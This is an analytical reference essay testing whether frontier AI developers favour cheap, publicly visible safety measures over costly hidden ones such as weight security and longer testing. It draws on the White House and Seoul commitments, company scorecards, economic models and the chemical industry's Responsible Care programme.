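# Which safety measures AI developers adopt: cost, visibility and the record from 2023 to 2026

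## The claim, the measures and how cost and visibility are judged

AI developers try to keep their models from causing serious harm by testing them for dangerous abilities, making them refuse certain requests, guarding the files that make up a model, publishing reports on risks, and occasionally holding a product back. From 2023 to 2025, US law required very little of this, so each company largely chose what to do and when.

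A common claim is that AI companies readily adopt safety measures that are cheap and easy for outsiders to see, and put off those that are expensive or hard to observe. The usual examples of neglected measures are protecting models from theft and testing for longer before release. A version of this claim had appeared by 2024, when Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that companies had the "trappings" of responsible AI "without a lot of the follow-through".

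The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The five that matter most are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok).

### A version that evidence could refute

The claim is that, across safety measures, adoption rises with visibility and falls with cost. Adoption covers how many frontier developers took a measure, how early they took it, and whether they kept it once it became inconvenient. Testing the claim requires judging cost and visibility before looking at adoption. Otherwise, anyone could explain the record after the fact by calling a neglected measure costly and a popular one low-cost.

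Cost and visibility are separate causes, and the most informative measures are those where one favors adoption and the other discourages it. If only cost matters, cheap measures should be about equally common whether or not people can see them. If only visibility matters, developers should also adopt expensive measures, as long as people notice them. The claim would be seriously weakened if several developers had adopted costly, hidden measures early, or had gone years without adopting cheap, visible ones.

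Hidden measures are hard to assess from public documents, which are all that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used to score companies. A company got a zero on an item if it had done nothing, or if it had done the work and published nothing about it. The researchers acknowledge that some companies may be keeping their word in private. But under this method an invisible measure will look neglected even if every developer carries it out, which is the pattern the claim predicts. A lack of published evidence is therefore only weak evidence that a developer hasn't adopted a measure. A developer's own admission, a leak, a security incident or a report from a tester with inside access is stronger evidence.

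### Weights, system cards and outside testing

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies them has the model, without paying to train it and without the developer's controls on its use. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage puts the size of a model with a trillion weights at a few terabytes, which would fit on a single hard disk. Protection for the weights can range from ordinary office security to defences against foreign intelligence agencies, and the research institute RAND has a five-level scale for it.

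A system card, or model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model. It describes what the model can do, which safety tests the developer ran and what safeguards it added.

External testing means that an organisation outside the company tests the model, sometimes before release. The testers include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits, such as METR. The amount of scrutiny varies widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user, and a select few got early or deeper access. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published.

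### What the companies promised

Critics and researchers mostly hold the companies to three sets of promises. All three began as voluntary commitments: public promises that no law enforces.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to have insiders and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable as AI-generated, publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models, research societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

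Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. xAI is not among them. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same matters came into force. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, and only the one on public reports requires a company to disclose anything to the public. The wording is also very vague in places, so it is unclear how much a company must do to have "advanced privacy". Anthropic still keeps a public account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, and updated it in July 2026.

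Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The policy archive AGORA holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it.

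The signatories also repeated almost every item on the White House list. They promised to be open about how they carried out all these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. That exception is broad. Four more companies signed in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) names the four as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai.

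The remaining promises are in the safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by the end of 2025. Typically a company names a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It promises to test for that ability, to tighten security and restrict use as a model gets close, and to stop if the safeguards fall short. All twelve companies write their own frameworks and provide for changing them.

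Part of this is now law in California. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework and publish a report on each new model, which can be a system card, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws that New York and Illinois have passed on the same subjects.

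A framework from 2024 is therefore better evidence of what a company does voluntarily than one from 2026. The change affects some measures much more than others. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves and that California law does not require them to accept an audit.

### How to judge cost

The cost of a measure covers the money, computing power and skilled staff it uses, the time it adds before a release, and the sales the developer loses. This definition follows *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an early essay by a member of the team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The essay separates lost performance, development effort and delay.

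Performance lost to safety measures can hurt a company more than its safety budget would suggest. If a safer model has to write two answers and pick the better one to match a less safe rival's performance, it needs twice the computing power for every request. The essay's author thought even a 10% handicap might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily. One of the examples was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. The products also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

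Friction inside the company is harder to price. Brundage argues that strong security hurts a developer mainly by slowing its work, far more than by requiring extra staff and hardware. If fewer employees can access the model weights, fewer can contribute, and frustrated researchers can leave for a competitor.

A measure counts as costly if it plausibly delays a release by weeks, takes computing power that training or products would otherwise use, slows research, or turns away paying customers. It counts as cheap if a small team can carry it out alongside a release. The distinction is rough because developers seldom publish what a single measure cost them.

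### How to judge visibility

Visibility is how well someone outside the company can check that the developer carried out a measure and did it well. It depends on who is checking. Anyone can read a safety framework, while customers find out that a request is blocked when they make it, or that a product is unavailable when they try to buy it.

Some information reaches only officials. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the unknowns.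 Much of a developer's security work, such as who can access the model weights on a given day, cannot be checked by anyone outside the company.

A measure counts as visible if the public or customers can check it without the developer's help, and as invisible if only a government or a tester under contract can see it. This is a judgement call, because a company that wants good relations with regulators may behave well even where only regulators are looking.

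### The four cells

| Cell | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and visible | Publishing a safety framework | A small policy team can write it; anyone can read it |
| Cheap and visible | Publishing a system card | It mostly writes up tests already done; its absence is obvious on release day |
| Cheap and visible | Paying outsiders who report flaws (a bug bounty) | Prizes are small beside revenue; the terms are public |
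| Cheap and invisible | Sharing information on risks with rivals and governments | It takes some staff time; the exchanges are confidential |
| Cheap and invisible | An internal channel for staff to raise safety concerns | It needs a procedure and a few people; outsiders see the written policy at most |
| Costly and visible | Filters against dangerous requests | They use computing power and block some legitimate customers; users meet the refusals |
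| Costly and visible | Withholding or restricting a product | The developer gives up sales; customers notice |
| Costly and invisible | Longer testing before release | Each week postpones revenue; outsiders see the release date and little of the work before it |
| Costly and invisible | Protecting weights from the most capable attackers | It slows research; the details are secret and a theft may never come to light |
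| Costly and invisible | Reserving computing power for safety research | It competes with training and products; the company's allocation is private |
| Costly and invisible | Halting development of a dangerous model | The developer may lose the whole investment; an unannounced model leaves no public trace |

External testing is missing because its cost varies too widely to give it a single place. A few days of testing through ordinary access costs little and lets the developer add a line about it to the system card. Months of work with internal documents and staff interviews would cost far more, but the public might see much the same line.

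Safety frameworks are also hard to judge on cost and visibility. Publishing one is cheap and visible, but the measures it promises, such as stronger security or a halt to development, are often costly and hidden. The company incurs those costs later, if at all.

A measure's cost also varies by company. A developer that gives away a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, has little reason to protect them from theft.

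### Changing costs and uneven quality

A measure can also move between cells over time. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, turning GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions took about nine months the first time. With the data and code already in place, the team could later produce a good model within three months. Brundage expects something similar in security if governments and companies share the research, and gives single sign-on (one login for many systems) as an example of a tool that made work both safer and easier. So when developers adopt a measure late, the reason may be that its cost has fallen, which would fit the claim. Costs can also rise again. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* warned that the old training methods would stop working on more capable models and that developers would have to build new ones.

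The other, more serious complication is that outsiders can often see that a measure exists but not how good it is. A system card may report that a model failed to help with a biological weapon, but that result means little if the testers tried for only an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Bug bounties have the same weakness. In 2024 the programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the White House wording was vague enough that even a bounty excluding jailbreaks could comply.

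This suggests a subtler form of the claim, in which a developer does the visible part of a single measure and saves on the rest. Counting published documents would not reveal this. Filters are easier to judge than most measures here, because outsiders can attack them and compare the results across companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes the safeguards of different models as wildly uneven.

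## Why a developer might favour cheap and visible measures

The claim doesn't require bad faith. A company that simply compares what a safety measure brings in with what it takes will tend to prefer measures that are cheap and visible. This reference uses a small model of its own to make the comparison explicit. A developer adopts a measure if

b + v·r + p·f > c + d

- b is the private benefit, which the developer gets even if nobody outside ever learns of the measure. A lower chance of losing its model to a thief is an example.
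- v is the chance, from 0 to 1, that outsiders can tell whether the developer took the measure, and r is the reward if they can: customers, recruits, goodwill among officials.
- p is the chance that someone penalises the developer for leaving the measure out, and f is the size of the penalty.
- c is the direct cost in money, staff and computing power.
- d is what the developer loses to rivals through delay.

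Harm to the public has no separate term. It counts only if it leads to a penalty or a lost reward for the developer, or if the people in charge care about it, in which case it belongs in b. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that failed self-regulation often harms a whole industry. So b is usually smaller than the benefit to everyone.

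### The model with invented numbers

All the figures in this table are made up, in millions of dollars, to show how the terms work against each other.

| Measure | b | v·r | p·f | c | d | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 − 2 = +9 |
| Four more weeks of testing | 10 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 5 | 60 | 19 − 65 = −46 |
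| Weight security against state agencies | 30 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.02 × 500 = 10 | 80 | 70 | 43 − 150 = −107 |
| Misuse classifier | 15 | 0.8 × 25 = 20 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 30 | 10 | 55 − 40 = +15 |

The developer publishes the framework and builds the classifier, a component that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. It skips the extra testing and the strong security. The classifier costs twenty times as much as the framework, but the developer still builds it because it is visible enough. If its visibility, v, fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the left side would drop to 37.5 and the developer would leave it out.

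The developer would not do the extra testing even if everyone could see it (v = 1), because the left side would reach only 35 against a cost of 65. If rivals waited too, so that d fell from 60 to 10, the developer would test for the full four weeks. A developer can therefore skip two measures for different reasons, and publicity would help with only one of them.

A large private benefit can lead a developer to adopt a measure that is both costly and invisible. Suppose the developer becomes convinced that a foreign competitor will copy its model, and b for weight security rises from 30 to 140. The left side is now 153 and the right side is 150, so the developer pays for the security even though hardly anyone will know about it.

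The reward can also be negative. Suppose a system card has the same numbers as the framework, but would have to report that the model gave real help with a biological weapon. If the resulting headlines make r equal to −10, the left side is 1 − 9 + 1 = −7, and the developer would rather not publish, even if publishing costs only $2 million. Something like this may have happened to Anthropic, which the US government forced to withdraw two models in June 2026. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *American government takes down Claude Fable*, one writer was astonished at how many people took the order as a response to Anthropic calling its models dangerous. The government's motive was in dispute, but if those people were right, Anthropic's candour led to the order.

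The cost of a measure can also change over time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary information sharing between AI companies and the US government to fall short as transparency becomes more expensive.

The model's weak point is b, which nobody outside the company can observe. Anyone could explain away a case that doesn't fit the model by saying that b must have been large. That explanation is sound only if there is separate evidence for it, such as a break-in that frightened the company or a customer who insisted on the measure.

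### Effort moves to what others can measure

The inequality treats each measure on its own, but developers have to divide the same specialists and the same weeks before a release among several measures. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed this problem in employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

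In the formal version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1), which tests measure with some error, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which nothing measures. B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is the rate at which extra work on task 2 becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of task 2, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of task 1. The best bonus for test scores then has the same sign as

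B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

When the two tasks compete more, C₁₂ is larger and the best bonus is smaller. The best bonus can even be zero or negative, although basic skills are well worth teaching. In the extreme case, where every hour spent on one task is taken from the other, any bonus for the measured task leads the teacher to put all their effort into it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice, where a job with neither is worthless. They prove that the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. A builder who takes some pleasure in the work will then put in a moderate amount of effort and won't mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can decide. A bonus for speed would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed, while a penalty would lead them to put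 none into it and to work less overall.

A frontier developer resembles the teacher, with the public, customers and officials in the place of the employer. These groups don't set the developer's pay by contract, but they can praise the measures they see. If the same people write system cards and would run any longer tests, more praise for system cards could mean less testing. In the adoption model, by contrast, rewarding one measure never harms another.

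How far the theory applies depends on how much the measures compete for the same resources. A company with billions of dollars can hire more lawyers to write policies without taking anyone off security work, but it can't so easily find more experts on biological weapons or add weeks to a release schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that teachers will do some unmeasured teaching even if nobody rewards it, which is b again. One of their remedies is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest. A developer could do much the same by giving its security team a budget that the product teams can't use.

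### What a cheap act proves

Signalling theory, which is about what outsiders can learn from a company's behaviour, partly contradicts the claim. Suppose a careful developer means to follow its safety framework and a careless one doesn't. If publishing a framework costs each $2 million and earns each $9 million in goodwill, both will publish, and someone who sees a framework can't tell which kind of developer wrote it.

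A safety measure distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one only if it is worth adopting for one and not for the other. Suppose an independent audit would cost the careful developer $5 million and the careless one $50 million, once the bad findings come out. If the reward for being audited is $20 million, only the careful developer will volunteer.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, whether political, reputational or monetary, on failing to keep a promise or carry out a threat. It distinguishes four ways to create that price:

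- A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models.
- It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building large testing facilities.
- It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of its systems.
- It can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front and may recover over time, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

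Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes the same four mechanisms in political science. It starts from the problem that states struggle to convey private information credibly and can end up at war when they fail.

Cheap visible acts are therefore weak evidence, and a developer seeking trust should choose measures that are both costly and visible. CSET, for example, credited Anthropic with making its safety commitments more credible by holding back its chatbot Claude and forgoing possible revenue. In the model, r depends partly on c, because outsiders have more reason to be impressed by an expensive act. If developers neglect costly measures even where everyone can see them, they either aren't seeking this kind of trust or don't think it is worth the cost.

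The reward for a cheap signal also shrinks as others copy it. Anthropic stood out when it published the first framework. Once a dozen companies had one, publishing no longer set a developer apart (in the model, r had fallen), but a leading developer without one would have looked bad (p·f had risen).

A framework can still constrain a company if breaking it would harm the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this was part of the original plan. The hope was that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly linked to safety. The more easily the company can rewrite the standard, the weaker this constraint becomes.

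This argument has limits. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that openness can conflict with security. If a developer described its defences in enough detail to convince a sceptic, the description might also help a thief get past them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers not only a signal's literal content but also the meaning it acquires from how a community uses it. A long system card may impress safety researchers but mean nothing to a bank choosing a chatbot, so r depends on whose approval the developer wants.

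### A precedent in the chemical industry

The chemical industry went through something similar, and the data on it are much better than the data on AI. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and required all members to take part.

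Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures and specialists companies should have, but each company decided how far to cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody from outside had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, using a federal inventory in which factories report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

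Large and well-known firms joined more often than others, as did firms that polluted more than their peers. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation across firms is 0.8. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because that method uses only the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about saying the programme did harm, and are more confident that it didn't speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

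King and Lenox suggest that a shared standard can work as a "smoke screen". Companies would otherwise respond to public pressure in different ways, which would let outsiders pick out the bad ones, but the standard makes them all look alike. An AI developer that did only the visible part of each measure would be just as hard to pick out.

In an early draft of their own study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that the firms that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that bias King and Lenox's comparison, and that the production data King and Lenox used were unreliable. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrects for firms' choice to join. The result was worse for the programme, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it.

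By contrast, slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same industry and period, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimate that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimate is shaky because it is significant only at the 10% level and depends entirely on the correction for which firms joined. In the raw figures, members had more accidents than non-members. But their explanation fits the b and c of the model well. Preventing accidents lowers a firm's insurance and liability costs, and may need little more than closer attention from managers, while cutting pollution often requires new equipment and brings in little money. The same programme, with the same publicity, seems to have worked where firms already had an interest in the result.

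Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but that didn't change much either. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company follows its procedures without checking whether they work.

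The nuclear power industry did better, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Its self-regulatory body twice gave its own assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on both impartial evaluation and a threat from campaigners or government. The certification studies suggest that evaluation alone may not be enough.

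The parallel with AI is imperfect. Frontier developers are few and under constant press attention, so one of them can't go unnoticed as it could among 1,500 firms. On the other hand, outsiders could look up a chemical plant's emissions in a public inventory, but there is no such inventory for the security of model weights.

### Explanations that the record has to separate

If developers adopted cheap, visible measures first and costly, hidden ones last, the order alone wouldn't show why. At least four explanations predict roughly the same order, and they have different implications for how to change it.

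Developers may mainly want a good reputation, in which case a measure's visibility should matter more to them than its cost. They might also lose interest in the measure once public attention moves elsewhere. If reputation is the motive, more outside inspection should help, provided inspectors look at the quality of the work.

Competition may lead a developer to release early because a rival is about to launch, even if it sincerely wants to test for another month. If competition is the reason, the developer's behaviour should change with the size of its lead, and it should accept a measure more readily when a law or an agreement binds all developers. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Making the pause more visible would do little to stop them.

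Some measures are late because they are hard. RAND's highest level of protection for model weights, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable state agencies. Karnofsky quotes RAND's judgement that reaching it is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Even a developer committed to safety would be late with such a measure, but it should already have hired people, started research and taken the easier steps. The difficulty of reaching SL5 doesn't excuse a company that has skipped those easier steps.

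Finally, developers may sincerely believe that some burdensome measures do little to improve safety. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, makes the best case for this view, arguing that developers should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Karnofsky gives three reasons why a very burdensome measure with a modest benefit can backfire. It takes up the time of the people in the company who care most about safety. Staff who find it unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. It can also turn others against safety work in general.

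Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one measure removes 10 units of risk for $50 million and five others each remove 6 units for $10 million. The five together remove 30 units for the same money, so a developer is right to skip the expensive one. Karnofsky similarly worries that Anthropic's focus on weight security may have drawn effort away from duller work that protects against more kinds of attack.

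The argument depends on whether reductions in risk add up. Karnofsky assumes that partial improvements are worth having, and rejects the view that anything short of dramatically better safety leads to near-certain disaster. If that view were right, the five cheap measures could be worth almost nothing. Letting companies judge which measures are worth their cost is also a problem, because a developer that simply wanted to save money would give the same justification. A sincere developer should be able to name the safety work it did instead, including some that brought it no publicity.

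## What company scorecards show and what they miss

Several groups have scored AI companies on dozens of safety measures. Their scorecards are a good place to start testing the claim, because the groups chose the measures for other reasons and applied the same standard to every company. The drawback is that outsiders compile the scorecards, largely from what the companies publish about themselves.

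### The White House commitments, item by item

Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each tied to an exact phrase in the text. They adapted their method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on openness alone. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the item described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For items about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship at the time, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

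Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117. Two people scoring at random would agree about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, the latest to sign, scored lowest with 13%.

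Those top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Many of the ten don't train frontier models. Adobe, for example, sells creative software, and Palantir sells data-analysis platforms. An average over all 16 can therefore give a misleading picture of frontier developers. xAI, which never signed, has no score.

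The table below sorts twelve of the 30 items by cost and visibility and shows how many companies earned each point, based on the paper's item-by-item scores. The row on bug bounties combines two items. The last three rows leave out Palantir, which got those points automatically.

| Cell | Measure | All 16 | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and visible | Reporting what the model can do | 16 | 6 |
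| Cheap and visible | Joining a forum on AI safety | 16 | 6 |
| Cheap and visible | Covering AI in a bug bounty | 8 | 6 |
| Cheap and visible | Publishing safety tests, including tests for severe dangers | 5 | 5 |
| Cheap and visible | Publishing the results of attacks on the model | 5 | 3 |
| Cheap and invisible | Belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information on risks | 7 | 6 |
| Cheap and invisible | Sharing non-public information with government | 2 | 2 |
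| Costly and invisible | Attacking the model to test for every danger on the White House list | 2 | 2 |
| Costly and invisible | Security controls for model weights | 4 | 4 |
| Costly and invisible | Limiting access to weights to staff who need it | 3 | 3 |
| Costly and invisible | A programme to detect insider threats | 1 | 1 |

The 16 companies as a group score badly on the costly and invisible measures, as the claim predicts. The pattern is weaker among the Forum members. Four of the six describe security controls for their model weights, while only three publish the results of attacks on their models, even though publishing them would cost very little.

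The table has no measures that are both costly and visible because none of the eight commitments clearly requires one. No company promised the White House that it would turn away customers or give up a product. So even if every score were accurate, the study couldn't show whether companies neglect weight security because it is expensive or because outsiders can't see it.

### Joining a forum and sharing information

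The information-sharing commitment allows a closer comparison because its items cost roughly the same and differ mainly in what outsiders can see. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they had all joined a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body. Seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum whose members share sensitive information about risks. These were Stability AI, which had made commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5%) shared non-public information with the government, under agreements that gave the institute access to their models before and after release.

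The fall from 100% to 12.5% is weaker support for the claim, and in particular for the part about visibility, than it appears. Handing a model to government testers takes more work than joining a consortium, so the two steps differ somewhat in effort as well as visibility. The researchers also couldn't observe any actual sharing. A Forum member got three of the four points on this commitment just for belonging to the right groups. The six members earned 20 of 24 points, 18 of them from membership. Two of the six earned the remaining point, for sharing with government, which membership couldn't satisfy.

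Their high average on this commitment (83%) therefore mostly reflects the fact that they joined the Forum. It would be the same whether the members had exchanged a great deal of value or nothing at all.

### What companies publish about their models

All 16 companies reported what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which seems right, because good benchmark results also advertise the model. Only five companies published safety tests that met the researchers' standard, and five published the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

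A company can put all of this in the same public document, so visibility can't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that some companies didn't run the tests. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety results but lost the point because none of the results concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That doesn't explain the missing results from adversarial testing, because Amazon, Google and Meta all described how they attacked their own models, or had others do it, but left out what they found.

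In the adoption model, v is the same for a benchmark result and an attack result, but r is positive for the benchmark result and possibly negative for the attack result. The usual version of the claim omits this difference, which also fits the subtler version, that developers save on the hidden part of a measure.

Testing by outsiders shows a similar gap. Half the companies earned the point for external red-teaming, but Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned it by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering every danger on the White House list. Google missed that point because its report didn't cover how a model interacts with other systems and tools. Meta and Amazon showed no sign of testing for such interactions or for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself.

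The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, at 92.2%. Half the companies scored 100% by default because their flagship models produced neither. The other eight averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. This fits the claim about cost and visibility well, because anyone with the right tool can check whether an image carries a mark, and there is a shared technical standard, C2PA, so companies don't have to invent their own. Six of those eight companies sit on C2PA's steering committee.

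### Cheap and visible measures that did badly

The bug bounty result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Bounties cost little, and companies have good reason to publicise them, since people must know about a bounty to submit reports. Yet companies averaged 34.4% on this commitment, and eight scored zero. Wang and colleagues found this especially surprising.

The scoring partly explains the exception. Companies were scored separately on whether they had set up bounties or prizes for flaws in their AI and whether they had added AI to an existing bounty programme. Google, Amazon and Meta had done only the second, so they got half marks. All six Forum members covered AI in some kind of bounty, but only two of the other ten companies (Adobe and Inflection) did. The exception therefore largely disappears among frontier developers, although a bounty's terms can still exclude the flaws that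 matter most.

No company earned points on the item for helping citizens understand what AI is, what it can do and where it falls short, though this should be cheap and very visible. The zero reflects a strict reading of the commitment more than neglect by the companies. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI did not get the point because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities and not its limitations.

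### Two averages for weight security

Wang and colleagues give two averages for the protection of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper. The difference comes from Palantir's score. The commitment has three items, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, which makes eight points, or 16.7%. The item-by-item scores also include three default points for Palantir, on the grounds that it isn't a frontier developer, which brings the total to 11 points, or 22.9%.

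The paper counts Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, which is consistent with the lower average. If Palantir gets full marks instead, ten companies scored zero. Leaving Palantir out would be more sensible, because it has no frontier weights to protect and neither score describes it accurately. The average is then eight points out of 45, or 17.8%.

None of these figures describes frontier developers very well. The six Forum members earned eight of 18 points for weight security, or 44%. This was their lowest score on any commitment, slightly below helping with society's greatest challenges (50%) and well below bug bounties (75%), public reporting (81%) and information sharing (83%). But the 44% includes three zeros for Meta, which gave its Llama weights away. Without Meta, the average rises to 53% and weight security is no longer the lowest score. Frontier developers are still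 weak on weight security, but much less so than the widely quoted 17% suggests.

### When a zero means silence

The study's main flaw as a test of the claim is that doing nothing and saying nothing earn the same zero. Let a be the share of companies that carry out a measure, and q the share of those companies that publish enough to prove it. If what they publish is true, then

score = a × q

When the measure is itself a publication, such as a report on what a model can do, every company that adopts it also discloses it, so q is 1 and the score equals adoption. For weight security, nobody outside the companies knows q. A score of 20% could mean that 80% of companies protect their weights well and a quarter of those say so, or that only 20% do and all of them say so.

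If the companies' statements are accurate, the Forum members' 44% is therefore a minimum, and the true share could be as high as 100%. The scores fit the claim, but they also fit the possibility that frontier developers secure their weights as diligently as they report benchmark results.

Some of the zeros do seem to reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of safeguards. IBM and Nvidia sell security services that include insider-threat detection, but both scored zero on that item because they don't clearly say that they use such tools to protect their own models. Anthropic didn't get the point for restricting access to weights because its policy described access-management tools without specifically mentioning weights.

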